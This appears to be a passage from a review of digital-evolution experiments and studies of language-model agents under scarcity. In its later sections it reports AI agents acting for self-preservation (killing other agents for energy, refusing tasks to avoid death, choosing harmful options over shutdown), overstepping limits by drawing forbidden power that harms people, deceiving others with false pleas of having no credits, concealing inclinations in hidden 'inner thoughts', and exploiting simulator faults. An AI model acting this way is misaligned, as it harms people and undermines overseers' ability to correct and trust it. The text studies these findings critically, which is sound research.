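2. The opponent wrote over the first two bytes of the thief's code, which had held a STEAL instruction.
3. The thief executed a second STEAL that was still intact. This put it ahead, with 179 units to 165.
4. The thief's processor returned to the start of its code, where the altered bytes sent it to an instruction that halted it.
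5. The opponent copied all 32 of its own bytes over the thief.

The thief's half of the ring still held 177 units, which would go to the new copy. This suggests a reason, largely unrelated to starvation, for leaving a partner's energy alone. A program that overwrites its partner passes all the partner's remaining energy to its own offspring, but stealing the energy first destroys a fifth of it. Stealing would then help only when the extra speed decided which program copied itself first. Jha and colleagues do not test this explanation separately.

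### How common theft was

In the main well-mixed runs, which lasted six million rounds, STEAL settled at low levels whether the researchers fixed the size of thefts or let programs change it. But the instruction took up two bytes, and a mutation in either could destroy it, so theft might have been rare simply because mutations kept breaking the code for it.

To check this, the researchers turned mutation off. They started with random code, made 1 per cent of the programs working copiers and separately put STEAL into 1 per cent. Thieves still settled below 20 per cent of the population in both well-mixed and local soups, so constant mutation cannot be the whole explanation. Programs also stole much less when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16, as the starvation argument predicts. Because the starting code was mostly random, the test doesn't show how an efficient thief would do in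 an established population of programs that don't steal.

The researchers then varied the size and efficiency of theft in well-mixed soups, running ten populations for each of 24 combinations. They also shortened STEAL to one byte, which made it easier to evolve and harder to break.

| Units taken per theft | Average share of thieves |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11.1% |
| 8 | 16.8% |
| 16 | 31.3% |
| 24 | 7.5% |
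| 32 | 22.6% |
| 64 | 30.0% |

The share of stolen energy that thieves kept made no clear difference to how common they were. Thieves averaged between 17 and 21 per cent of the population whether they kept 25, 50, 75 or 95 per cent of what they took. Jha and colleagues conclude that wasteful theft alone does not explain why thieves stayed a minority.

The results also count against starvation as the main explanation. By the formula above, a pair would lose 143 units if the thief took 16 units at every step at 25 per cent efficiency, but only 19.8 at 95 per cent, so thieves should have done far better at 95 per cent. They did not, and larger thefts did not consistently hold them back either. A theft of 64 units may do less damage than its size suggests, because many victims have less than that.

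The share of thieves probably varied widely between populations, which the averages don't show. For thefts of 16 units, the standard error was 5.2 percentage points. If that reflects variation among the 40 populations tested at that size, thieves must have been a majority in at least one of them.

In another experiment, Jha and colleagues changed several rules at once. Programs with more than 128 units of energy stopped receiving free energy, a new instruction let programs give energy away without loss, and the richer program in each pair ran first instead of sharing the time. When each theft took 16 units, stealing spread through a large part of the population. It did not spread this way when the system chose at random which program ran first. They take this as evidence that selection acts on theft through its effect on energy. It also means the low rates in the main runs depended on the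 rules for turning energy into running time.

### Who copies, and when that is decided

To find out what held thieves back, the researchers built a simpler model without machine code. Each of its 1,000 agents either always cooperates or always defects, which here means stealing. The model pairs them at random every generation. Two cooperators gain 2 units each, and two defectors lose 0.5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2.

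In each pair, one agent's strategy then replaces the other's. An agent's chance of being the one that copies equals its share of the pair's energy. The researchers changed only the order of events.

| Order of events | Strategy that takes over |
|---|---|
| Interact, compare energy, copy | Defection |
| Compare energy, interact, copy | Cooperation |
| Compare energy, copy, interact | Cooperation |

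Suppose a defector and a cooperator start with 10 units each. If they interact first, the defector has 13.5 units and the cooperator 8 when the model compares them, so the defector has a 63 per cent chance of copying. If the model compares them before they interact, the chance is 50 per cent.

In the second ordering, the defector still steals, but too late to affect the copying. Copying changes only an agent's strategy, so a defector that copies a cooperator keeps the stolen energy but now cooperates. Mixed pairs therefore give neither strategy a lasting advantage. Cooperators pull ahead because two cooperators gain energy when they meet, while two defectors lose it. In the third ordering, copying gives both agents the same strategy before they interact, so a defector never has a cooperator to exploit.

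Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez had already shown in *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics* that the timing of reproduction can change which strategy wins. In their model, agents reproduce according to their recent payoffs, which then return to zero. If reproduction follows every encounter, the outcome depends only on how the two strategies do against each other, not on how each does against itself. In one of their games, one strategy earns more whatever the partner does, but when it meets its rival, it earns 0.25 and the rival earns 0.75. The rival usually takes over if reproduction follows every encounter, but the better strategy wins if agents have about ten encounters between reproductions.

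In Jha and colleagues' model, savings weaken this effect. If the defector and the cooperator each start with 100 units, the theft raises the defector's chance of copying to only about 51 per cent. Defectors still took over whenever new gains counted toward the chance of copying.

The researchers next let agents inherit the order of events along with their strategy. Cooperators took over when two defectors lost energy or broke even. When two defectors gained 1 unit each, cooperators kept a substantial share of the population but did not eliminate defection. In the earlier example, two programs that each steal once still gain energy, so the soup may be closer to this last case, which would fit the fact that thieves persisted in it.

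The model does not show that programs in the soup evolved to copy before a theft could affect them. A theft in the soup immediately changes both programs' speeds, which resembles the order of events in which defectors win. To avoid being put at a disadvantage by a theft, a program has to disable or overwrite its partner quickly. The opponent did this in the traced interaction, but one trace is not enough to tell how often it happened.

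For AI agents that pay for their own computing, the model raises the question of how soon stolen money could buy more running time or more copies. A delay would leave time to discover and reverse the theft, which the model does not allow for.

### Scarce energy, uneven energy and neighbours

Earlier models had already shown that simple agents that meet at random can cooperate. *Coexistence of cooperators and defectors in well mixed populations* (2011) describes agents that reproduce and exchange limited resources. A defector takes a set amount from its partner, or everything the partner has if that is less. Scarcity therefore changes the payoffs, and cooperators and defectors can coexist indefinitely. In *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents*, Requejo (2013) found that only defectors survive when resources are abundant, but cooperators can survive when resources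 fall below a threshold. Stealing from an agent with few resources gains less, which may also have limited theft in the Z80 soup.

When every program received the same energy, stealing stayed limited in both well-mixed and local soups. Programs in local soups were more alike and had more complex structure than those in well-mixed soups. Copies in local soups stayed near their relatives, so programs that did not steal often met others like themselves.

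Location mattered much more when Jha and colleagues gave some parts of the grid more energy than others. Well-mixed populations survived but remained simple copiers with little energy. The researchers call this a collapse and attribute it to an unpredictable energy supply, not to a takeover by thieves. In local soups, efficient copiers first appeared in the rich areas and later spread to poorer ones, and the populations kept far more energy.

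In other experiments, spatial structure helped replicators survive parasites. According to *Multilevel Selection in Models of Prebiotic Evolution II*, simulated replicators with parasites are unstable when they mix freely, but either spatial structure or separate compartments can stabilise them. In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) studied Stringmol, a system in which programs copy other programs that bind to them. Parasites get themselves copied without copying anything in return. Early experiments without spatial structure quickly ended in extinction. On a grid, eight of twenty populations survived for two million time steps.

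In the survivor examined most closely, replicators evolved two kinds of defence. One was an extra step that added the same delay to every copy, which reduced the parasites' advantage from being short. The other was a series of checks that a partner's code had to pass before copying could start. At one point only 323 of 5,671 reactions involved parasites. Replicators then lost some of their defences, which were no longer needed, and parasites returned.

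Stringmol's parasites could also gain an advantage by dropping the code for copying, because replicators copied shorter parasites faster. Thieves in the Z80 soup couldn't do this, since they still had to copy themselves and fit STEAL into the same 32 bytes. This may be why well-mixed Z80 populations survived theft while Stringmol's early populations died out.

Parasites do not always weaken a spatial population. In *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation*, Colizzi and Hogeweg (2016) found that strong parasites could indirectly lead replicators to evolve faster copying.

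Space does not always favour cooperation. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, compared two rules for the order of birth and death, assuming that interactions only slightly affect reproduction. If a random individual dies first and its neighbours compete to replace it, space can favour cooperation. If an individual reproduces first and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, space gives cooperators no advantage, because they compete with their own relatives for places. In large well-mixed populations, the order makes almost no difference. Both rules count the gains from interaction before anyone reproduces, so this does not contradict the timing effect that Jha and colleagues found.

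### Earning energy by doing sums

In the last set of experiments, programs could earn energy by calculating correctly and spend it on anything. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, a correct answer had instead given a program more chances to interact. Free energy in the new experiments went only to programs whose reserves were below a threshold, such as a quarter of the maximum.

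Each program received a number and could add either a small constant to it (the solo task) or its partner's number (the joint task). Reading the partner's number took more instructions. If both programs solved the solo task, each earned 120 units, and if both solved the joint task, each earned 144. If they solved different tasks, the solo solver earned 168 and the joint solver 48. A program therefore earned more from the solo task whatever its partner did, as with stealing in the earlier table.

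Programs solved fewer tasks when free energy was easier to get. When free energy was scarce, they largely switched from the solo task to the joint one. Stealing rose for a while as the code for the joint task evolved, then fell. Local populations solved the joint task more often than well-mixed ones.

The limit on reserves may have made this cooperation easier. A program that already held 111 units would reach the maximum of 255 with either 144 or 168 more, so it would gain nothing by choosing the solo task instead. Cooperation also depended on easy access to the partner's number. When programs had to evolve their own way of communicating it, they solved the joint task much less often and the solo task more.

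### Taking without stealing

Jha and colleagues chose the supply of 24 units after trying amounts from 12 to 64. With too little energy, programs starved before they could copy themselves, and with too much, they could get all they needed without interacting. The main results therefore come from a level of scarcity chosen to make interaction matter.

The researchers also excluded theft without loss. In the earlier example, lossless theft would leave two thieves with 13 units each, the same as two programs that did not steal, apart from the overhead of executing STEAL. Thieves were no more common at 95 per cent efficiency than at 25, so nothing suggests that they would suddenly take over at 100. This untested case matters for AI agents that pay their own way, because money can often change hands with almost no loss.

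Low rates of STEAL also don't rule out other kinds of taking, such as the overwriting that even "cooperative" programs did. The researchers disabled STEAL and took the energy for each instruction from the program whose memory it used, regardless of which processor ran it. Some programs then evolved to run copying code in their partner's half of the ring, so the copying used the partner's energy.

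## Core War: programs evolved by a language model to outlast rivals

Programs in the Z80 soups gained by taking energy or by copying themselves over their partners. In Core War, a programming game from 1984, programs compete to be the last one running. People have written programs for it ever since. In January 2026, researchers at MIT and the company Sakana AI published an experiment in which a language model helped evolve new ones.

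### How a program dies

D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney created Core War, and Dewdney popularised it in *Computer Recreations*, his Scientific American column. Coreworld, the early soup of random instructions, was based on Core War. Players write short programs called warriors, and a simulator puts them at random places in a shared memory. The memory is a ring, so the last cell is next to the first. Metcalf (2023), in *Core War Frequently Asked Questions (rec.games.corewar FAQ)*, gives the standard tournament settings as 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and up to 80,000 steps per battle.

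At each step, every surviving program executes one instruction. A program starts with one thread, which keeps track of the next instruction to run, and it can start more threads with the SPL instruction. A thread ends if it executes a DAT instruction, and a program dies when it has no threads left.

In Core War, any program can read, run or overwrite any cell, and the usual attack is to write a DAT where a rival's thread will reach it. In Tierra, programs could run their neighbours' code but could not overwrite it while the neighbours lived.

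Human players have found several ways to outlast rivals. Bombers write DATs across memory at regular intervals, scanners look for the rival before attacking, and replicators run many copies of their own code. Roughly speaking, bombers beat scanners, scanners beat replicators, and replicators beat bombers. "Vampires" divert a rival's threads into their own code, much as Tierra's hyper-parasites captured processors.

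The simplest warrior, the imp, is a single instruction that copies itself into the next cell. Its thread then moves to that cell and runs the copy, so the imp travels around the whole ring in 8,000 steps. Imps are hard to kill but rarely kill other warriors.

### Breeding against past champions

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) start with one warrior and evolve a second to beat it. They then evolve a third to do well against the first two, and so on, without changing the earlier champions. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must continually evolve just to keep up with rivals that are also evolving.

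GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2025, generated the mutations. The researchers gave it a short manual for the game's language and some example programs, then asked it to write new warriors or improve existing ones. The model received no battle results. The simulator scored each new warrior, and the score determined whether the warrior was kept.

A language model can add several working instructions at once, whereas the earlier soups relied on small copying errors. The warriors still don't plan, but their code reflects what the model learned from human programmers as well as what selection favoured.

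To keep the search from settling too early on one kind of program, Kumar and colleagues sorted warriors into a grid by how many threads they started and how many different memory cells they accessed. Each square held only the best warrior found for it so far, so a mediocre program could survive if it was unusual. When the researchers put all the warriors in a single square, the search produced weaker programs.

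The score depended on how long a warrior survived and how many others were still running. If a battle has N programs and lasts T steps, the formula is

fitness = sum, over every step the program is alive, of (N / T) ÷ (number of programs alive).

The table applies this to a battle of 80,000 steps between two programs, A and B.

| What happens | A's fitness | B's fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Both survive to the end | 1 | 1 |
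| B dies at step 60,000 and A survives | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| B dies at step 20,000 and A survives | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| B dies at step 20,000 and A at step 40,000 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A gains by killing B, and gains more the earlier it does so. But if A then crashes halfway through the battle, it gets less than it would have from a draw.

In larger battles, killing one rival raises a program's reward by less. The survivor's reward per step doubles when one of two programs dies, but when one of eleven dies, the other ten, including the killer, each receive only 10 per cent more. A program still keeps the whole benefit of its own survival. As the number of past champions grew, the formula therefore gave warriors less reason to attack any one rival, though a program that outlived all ten could still receive eleven times its starting reward per step.

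The score rewarded outliving others, so it is unsurprising that the programs evolved to attack. The language model's programs also exploited faults in the simulator, so Kumar and colleagues had to modify it. They mention programs that produced enormous numbers through exponential growth. Standard Core War prevents this by wrapping numbers, like addresses, back to zero when they reach the size of the memory.

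### Specialists and generalists

Kumar and colleagues first tested a single round of evolution, running a separate search of 1,000 iterations against each of 294 warriors written by people. For comparison, they had the language model write warriors without evolution.

| Warriors tested | Share of human warriors |
|---|---|
| One written by the model without evolution, on average | 1.7% beaten |
| The best of eight written by the model | 22.1% beaten by at least one |
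| All the evolved specialists together | 89.1% beaten by at least one; 96.3% beaten or tied |
| One evolved specialist, on average | 27.9% beaten or tied |

The figure of 96.3 per cent means that for 283 of the 294 human warriors, at least one evolved program could do as well or better. But a typical evolved program lost to most of the human warriors, because it had adapted to one opponent.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *CodeClash*, found a similar gap when language models wrote Core War programs directly and revised them between rounds, with access to logs of earlier battles. The researchers arranged 264 human-written programs on a ladder, and a model could move up only by beating the program in front of it. GPT-5 mini climbed furthest, reaching number 260, although it had the lowest Core War rating of the eight models when they played one another. Adapting to a series of fixed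 opponents evidently did not make it good against opponents that were also changing.

Evolving over many rounds made the warriors in *Digital Red Queen* more general. Kumar and colleagues ran 96 independent lineages, each starting from a different human-written warrior, and tested the champions against 317 human-written programs that the search had not used as opponents. The share they beat or tied rose, on average, with the number of rounds. One warrior, chosen by the researchers as an example, beat 80 per cent of the programs. Evolving warriors against up to ten past champions, rather than only the latest, reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the champions by 77 per cent.

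Kumar and colleagues did not use the game's usual benchmarks, so it is unclear how good these programs are by its standards. One Hacker News reader reported a "quick and dirty" check of two of the published warriors, which scored 34 and 85 on one such benchmark. The reader cited a score of 93 for a warrior from an older evolution program. The strategies that did best in this experiment may therefore not be the best available.

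### Similar results from different code

The 96 lineages also grew more alike in behaviour as the rounds went on, though not in source code. Kumar and colleagues represented each warrior's behaviour as a list of its scores against the 317 human programs. They compare the result to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve similar traits, such as eyes, by different genetic routes.

The effect was weak. It did not appear in every lineage, and the researchers could see it only when they combined data from many lineages. According to the curve they fitted, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

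Some of the similarity may also come from improvement alone, since programs that beat most opponents will have similar lists of scores however they do it. Another possible cause is that all the lineages used the same language model, which may have tended to produce certain strategies whatever program it started from. *DEI* (2026) extends the method to several language models, but they share their champions, which could also make the lineages more alike. Separate lineages, each using a different model, would better test whether the shared model causes the similarity.

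One of the researchers wrote in the Hacker News discussion that the populations had converged on similar behaviour "specifically regarding memory coverage and thread spawning". But the paper measured convergence by warriors' results against human-written programs, and two warriors could get the same results with very different numbers of threads. Its evidence about threads and memory comes from a separate analysis of the grids.

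### Many threads, one turn

Kumar and colleagues averaged the scores from 1,920 grids. The warriors that did best started many threads and accessed little of the memory. Among warriors with few threads, those that accessed more of the memory did better.

The extra threads did not give a program more processor time. Metcalf explains that a program's threads wait in a queue and only one of them runs each turn. Over 80,000 steps, a program executes 80,000 instructions whether it has one thread or the maximum of 8,000 throughout, in which case each thread executes ten. Some human-written scanners exploit this by planting SPL instructions that make a rival start thousands of useless threads, which greatly slows its useful ones.

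Threads helped a program survive because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, a rival has to stop every one of them. If the threads run in different places, a single DAT may stop only a few. Even if every thread is about to hit a DAT, each can end only when its turn comes, so a program with 8,000 threads will last at least another 8,000 steps. That is a tenth of the battle, and it adds at least 0.1 to the program's score in a contest between two programs.

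Spare threads give a program redundancy rather than more resources. It can lose some threads and carry on, but it can't do any more work per step than before. In the later versions of Tierra, by contrast, extra processors let programs divide up the work of copying. Whether starting extra processes brings more computing power or only redundancy therefore depends on the allocation rule.

Memory coverage counted the different cells a program accessed, but a rival could overwrite any of them a moment later, so coverage also did not measure how much memory a program held. An imp accesses the entire memory with one thread but holds only its current position, which keeps changing. Moving around or spreading out may have protected programs with few threads in a similar way, though Kumar and colleagues did not test why coverage helped them.

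The pattern in the grids is also only a rough guide. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the scores is "not strictly justified", because each score depends on the opponents in that round. Survival might explain part of the link with threads, since a program that lives longer has more time to start them. The researchers also chose the two traits in advance, so the grids would not show whether the best warriors shared some other habit, such as attacking early or copying their code to a safer place.

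Limiting the number of threads would be a direct test. Metcalf lists a tournament that allows each program only eight threads, compared with the usual 8,000. If having many threads kept the best warriors alive, evolution under that limit should favour another trait, perhaps wider memory coverage.

### What a survival score favoured

Sakana AI's web page about the experiment, *Digital Red Queen*, suggests that such simulations could help people anticipate how AI systems will compete in the real world. The experiment supports a narrow conclusion about whether agents that must persist will gather resources. Rewarding programs for surviving and outliving others favoured programs that were hard to remove, and the best of them achieved this without getting more processor time or spreading across the memory.

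However, programs in Core War can accumulate little. Killing a rival does not give the survivor extra turns, and a program cannot save turns for later or keep others out of its cells. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same score would have favoured hoarding in a world that allowed it.

Redundancy also took unusually few resources. Starting a thread took one turn, and keeping it alive slowed the program's other threads but required no additional processor time or memory. An AI agent that rents its computers would have to pay for every backup copy it kept running, so it could have a reason to acquire more money in order to become harder to remove.

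## Language model agents in a world where energy runs out

In *Digital Red Queen*, a language model wrote the competing programs but took no part in their battles. Other researchers have put language models inside simulated worlds, where the model decides each of an agent's moves and the agent dies when its energy runs out. These agents can read the rules and reason about the consequences, which no program in a soup could do. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) studies how such agents behave when nobody tells them to survive.

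### The rules of the grid

The world was a grid of 30 by 30 cells, based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of simple agents that gather resources. At each step, the software sent the model a text with the agent's energy, its surroundings, messages from nearby agents and its own notes from the last three steps. The model replied with a summary, some "thoughts" and an action.

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
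| Move one cell | Costs 2 units of energy |
| Stay | Costs 1 unit |
| Send a message | Costs 1 unit |
| Reproduce | Costs 150 units |
| Step onto an energy source | Gains 50 units and uses up the source |
| Share | Gives a nearby agent a chosen amount |
| Attack | Kills a nearby agent and takes its energy |

When an agent died, the software removed it and stopped asking the model for its moves, but the model itself was unaffected. Theft was a ready-made action in the prompt, and it killed the victim. In the Z80 soup, theft had to evolve from random code, and the victim could still fight back.

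The prompt contained no goal of surviving, but its wording was hardly neutral. It included the rule that "you die" if energy dropped below zero and the option to "attack and kill" others. It also gave the agent's age as "steps survived" and included a request for its "thoughts and feelings". Masumori and Ikegami tried replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and found similar behaviour in preliminary tests. They don't report changing the rest of the vocabulary.

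### Two agents and no food

To test extreme scarcity, the researchers put two agents side by side in a world with no energy sources and gave each 20 units of energy. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps. Killing the other could at best double that, and the killer would then starve too. But the agents could see only a small area, so they could not observe that the rest of the world had no energy sources.

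GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The GPT-4.1 and Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. The researchers then added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent.

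The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but there were probably six per condition, because every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth. The averages also fit. Under the game wording, GPT-4o agents shared an average of 0.5 times, with a standard deviation of 1.22, which is the result if they shared three times in one trial and never in the other five. The table converts the results to counts and includes a second experiment, in which the researchers told agents to fetch treasure.

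| Model (trials out of six) | Attacked | Attacked, "game" wording | Shared | Obeyed, safe path | Obeyed, poisoned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
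| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Samples this small can reveal only large differences. If the game sentence had no effect, chance would still produce a gap as wide as GPT-4o's five against one about 8 per cent of the time. The gap between GPT-4o and a model with no attacks is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce it only about 1.5 per cent of the time. A zero in the table doesn't mean that a model would never attack, since a model that attacked in 30 per cent of such situations would have about a 12 per cent chance of making no attacks in six trials.

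Masumori and Ikegami's results don't support their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro under the original wording.

### Treasure beyond the poison

In the treasure experiment, the prompt told the agent to go north and collect the treasure within 20 steps. When the path was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini obeyed in all six trials. In the other version, the agent had to cross a poisoned area, and the prompt warned that the agent would "die soon" if it stepped there. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each obeyed in only two of six trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still obeyed every time.

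Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. However, some agents may have turned back because they judged the task impossible. An agent couldn't collect the treasure if it died first, and it couldn't tell from the word "soon" whether it would live long enough to reach it.

A single survival drive, stronger in some models than in others, doesn't seem to explain both experiments. If it did, the models that attacked most should also have been the most reluctant to cross the poison. GPT-4o fits that pattern, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials and always crossed, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away but usually turned back.

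### Reproduction without evolution

The researchers also watched agents reproduce in a world with plenty of energy. To limit costs, they used only GPT-4o-mini, and they switched off sharing and attacking. The population grew exponentially over 200 steps, and few agents died. Nobody had told the agents to reproduce, though reproducing was one of the few actions available to them.

Most agents reproduced soon after reaching the required 150 units of energy, while others saved more first. Agents with a higher average energy at reproduction also varied more in that energy from one birth to the next. Masumori and Ikegami compare this to Taylor's law, a relationship between mean and variance that ecologists find in animal populations. The 150-unit minimum would produce some of this pattern by itself, because an agent whose average is close to the minimum can't have varied much.

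The agents did not evolve, though their growth may look like that of Tierra's first programs. Every offspring ran on the same model with the same standing instructions, and no copying errors changed either. Some agents left more descendants than others, but without inherited differences between agents, selection could not change the population.

The behaviour must therefore have come from the text the models learned from, the later training that turned them into assistants, and the prompt. Evolution contributed only indirectly, by shaping the people who wrote the text.

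### A survival heuristic or a familiar story

Masumori and Ikegami argue that human writing is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. They think language models absorb this reasoning as rules of thumb for survival, which then guide the models' behaviour when resources run short.

The model may instead be playing a role. A scenario with two starving agents, an option to kill and a request to describe feelings resembles many stories in its training data, and the model may simply be continuing the story. One agent told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack," which could be a line from a film script. Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether such behaviour reflects "genuine goal formation or sophisticated pattern matching".

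GPT-4o attacked less when told it was in a "game", and there are two possible explanations. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct, which had less reason to operate when nothing was at stake. But calling the situation a game also changed the genre of the story, which could have reduced the attacks too.

Two changes to the experiment would better distinguish a survival heuristic from role-play. Researchers could keep the rules but describe them in dry technical terms, with "quota" for energy, "removal from the list" for death and "transfer" for attack. They could also keep the dramatic wording but change the rules so that killing brings no energy, and tell the agent about the change. A survival heuristic should produce attacks in the first version but not the second, and role-play should do the reverse. Running the same tests on models before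 their assistant training would show how much of the behavior comes from the text they were first trained on.

An agent with access to a real bank account could do harm even if it were only role-playing, because any theft would still move real money. But if the behaviour is role-play, that would suggest developers could prevent much of it by changing the agent's instructions.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, tested the effect of wording on a larger scale. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which an AI system faces a threat, such as being shut down, and must choose between an ethical option that may end its operation and a harmful one that preserves it. With the basic wording, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose the harmful option in 8.2 per cent of cases. This rose to 46.4 per cent when they added a few sentences that stressed its mission and said shutdown would leave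 it "an inactive, useless entity". Two other small models also chose it more often with the added sentences, but in less than 15 per cent of cases.

The format of the question had an even larger effect. Lu and colleagues asked 20 models for both a "superficial thought" to show users and a concealed "inner thought". GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9 per cent of its superficial thoughts and 92.7 per cent of its inner ones. The researchers take such gaps as a sign that models hide their real inclinations, though they acknowledge that there is no agreed way to reveal them. However, asking for a concealed thought also invites the model to write as a character who is hiding something.

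In their most useful experiment for this dispute, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with self-preservation in three small models, then strengthened or weakened it while the models answered. The models made harmful choices more often when the pattern was stronger and less often when it was weaker. These choices therefore depend partly on internal activity that researchers can measure and adjust. The same pattern might also be active when a model writes dialogue for a fictional character who wants to live, so a further test would need to compare the two cases.

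### Other worlds and newer models

All eight models in the 2025 study are now old. Researchers have since built similar worlds, some with newer models, but they also changed the rules, so their results can't show how today's models would behave in the original two-agent test.

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tested 11 models of roughly the same generation and explicitly told agents to survive for 13 turns. Four agents running on the same model could draw power from a shared battery or take ten units at a time from a forbidden grid. They warned the agents in the prompt that using the grid would harm people by cutting power to homes and hospitals. Scarcity significantly changed the behaviour of five of the 11 models, and several used the grid more often when power was short. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used it. Agents hardly ever gave each other power.

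But some of these agents took far more power than they needed to survive. In the scarce condition, 2.5 extra units would have kept each agent running to the end, so four visits to the grid would have been plenty for the whole group. Groups running on Qwen 2.5 72B averaged 31.3 visits, and 19.7 even when every agent started with enough power to finish. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes another simulated world in which agents were relatively aggressive when food was plentiful, although they shared energy under all conditions.

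In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), agents running on five small open models lost energy for every token (a word or piece of a word) they generated. The amount rose with the square root of the model's size, so a model with nine billion parameters lost one and a half times as much per token as one with four billion. Agents earned energy by answering exam questions and shut down when they ran out, after which only a donation could revive them.

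The prompt told all the agents to stay active, but their stated objective varied. Agents told to maximise their own energy made no donations in the main experiment. When told to maximise the group's total energy, one model spent 29 per cent of its actions on donations, sometimes giving away energy it needed to keep running. It ran out at least once in two of its five runs, which had never happened under the selfish objective.

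In another version, agents could spend ten units to make a job worthless to everyone. They did this only four times across all the runs, but sabotage gained them no energy and used up a turn. Agents had no way to steal, so the result is little evidence about whether they would. Halving the number of jobs did not cause a general collapse.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models for much longer. Ten agents lived in a simulated town for up to 15 days, where they could work, vote, trade, steal, fight and burn down buildings. They needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it reached zero. The table gives results from one representative run per population.

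| Model running the agents | Survivors out of ten | Level of violence | Confirmed false claims of having no credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Extreme | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low | 0 |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Medium | 7 |

Violent populations did not consistently survive better or worse than peaceful ones. Most crime was unrelated to acquiring resources. In the mixed population, 24 of 237 recorded offences were thefts, and the rest were assaults, threats and arson.

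The Claude agents committed no crimes, but they made the most false pleas for help. An agent would tell others that it had no credits and was about to shut down, while the town's ledger showed that it still had some. The count of 18 is higher than the number of separate incidents, because it includes every message and an agent often sent the same plea to several others. Still, counting only thefts would have missed these attempts to get resources by deception.

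Gizmodo reported that all ten GPT-5-mini agents failed to take the actions needed to survive and died within a week. This is hard to reconcile with Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that all models have some form of survival-oriented behaviour.

Claude models were among the least aggressive in three of these simulated worlds. They never attacked in the two-agent test, almost never used the forbidden grid, and committed no crimes in the town when all its agents were Claude models. AI companies train their models on broadly similar human writing, so a lasting difference between developers' models suggests that later training matters at least as much as the survival stories in that writing.

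The prompts in *Emergence World* also encouraged drama. They warned agents "YOU WILL DIE" if their energy ran out, told one to "take what you can" and instructed another to "manufacture productive conflict". All the models received the same prompts, so the wording can't explain the differences between models, but it makes the town a poor test of what agents do unprompted. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town with a newer Grok model. In one study, the agent whose role called for conflict committed 90 per cent of the crimes. In another, agents starved while still holding credits that could have bought energy.

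## Agents that have to pay for their own computing

In those simulated worlds, energy and credits were numbers in a researcher's program, but some developers now give agents real money and bills to pay. In a February 2026 interview summarised by TBPN Digest (2026), the developer Sigil Wen presented an agent that could rent computers, buy web domains and pay for its own use of a language model, without a person approving each step.

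### A wallet and a running bill

The software, Conway Research's *Automaton*, is open source and wraps around an existing language model. Its makers sum up the idea in one line: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." An automaton works like this:

1. On first run, the software creates a cryptocurrency wallet. The person starting it supplies a name and a first instruction, called the genesis prompt.
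2. At each turn, the software shows the model its balance and recent history. The model picks an action, such as writing code or sending money, and sees the result.
3. Between turns, a background program keeps checking the balance, even while the agent sleeps.
4. As the balance falls, the agent's behaviour changes in set stages.

| Balance | What changes |
|---|---|
| Normal | The agent uses the best models and runs frequent checks |
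| Low | It switches to a cheaper model, slows its checks and drops inessential tasks |
| Critical | It uses the model as little as possible and looks for "any path to revenue" |
| Zero | It stops |

An automaton can operate only while it keeps running, and its makers' text also presents survival as something to work for. But the makers also wrote the stages, so an automaton that economises when it runs short of funds is following its program. Its thrift would be weak evidence of how agents respond to scarcity when nobody has told them what to do.

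The makers also give every automaton a "constitution" of three laws. The first forbids harming, deceiving or stealing from people and takes priority over the agent's survival. The second forbids spam and scams. An agent in the critical stage therefore has to look for any source of revenue except several of the easiest, which the laws forbid. The software stops the agent from editing the constitution, but whether the agent obeys it depends on the model.

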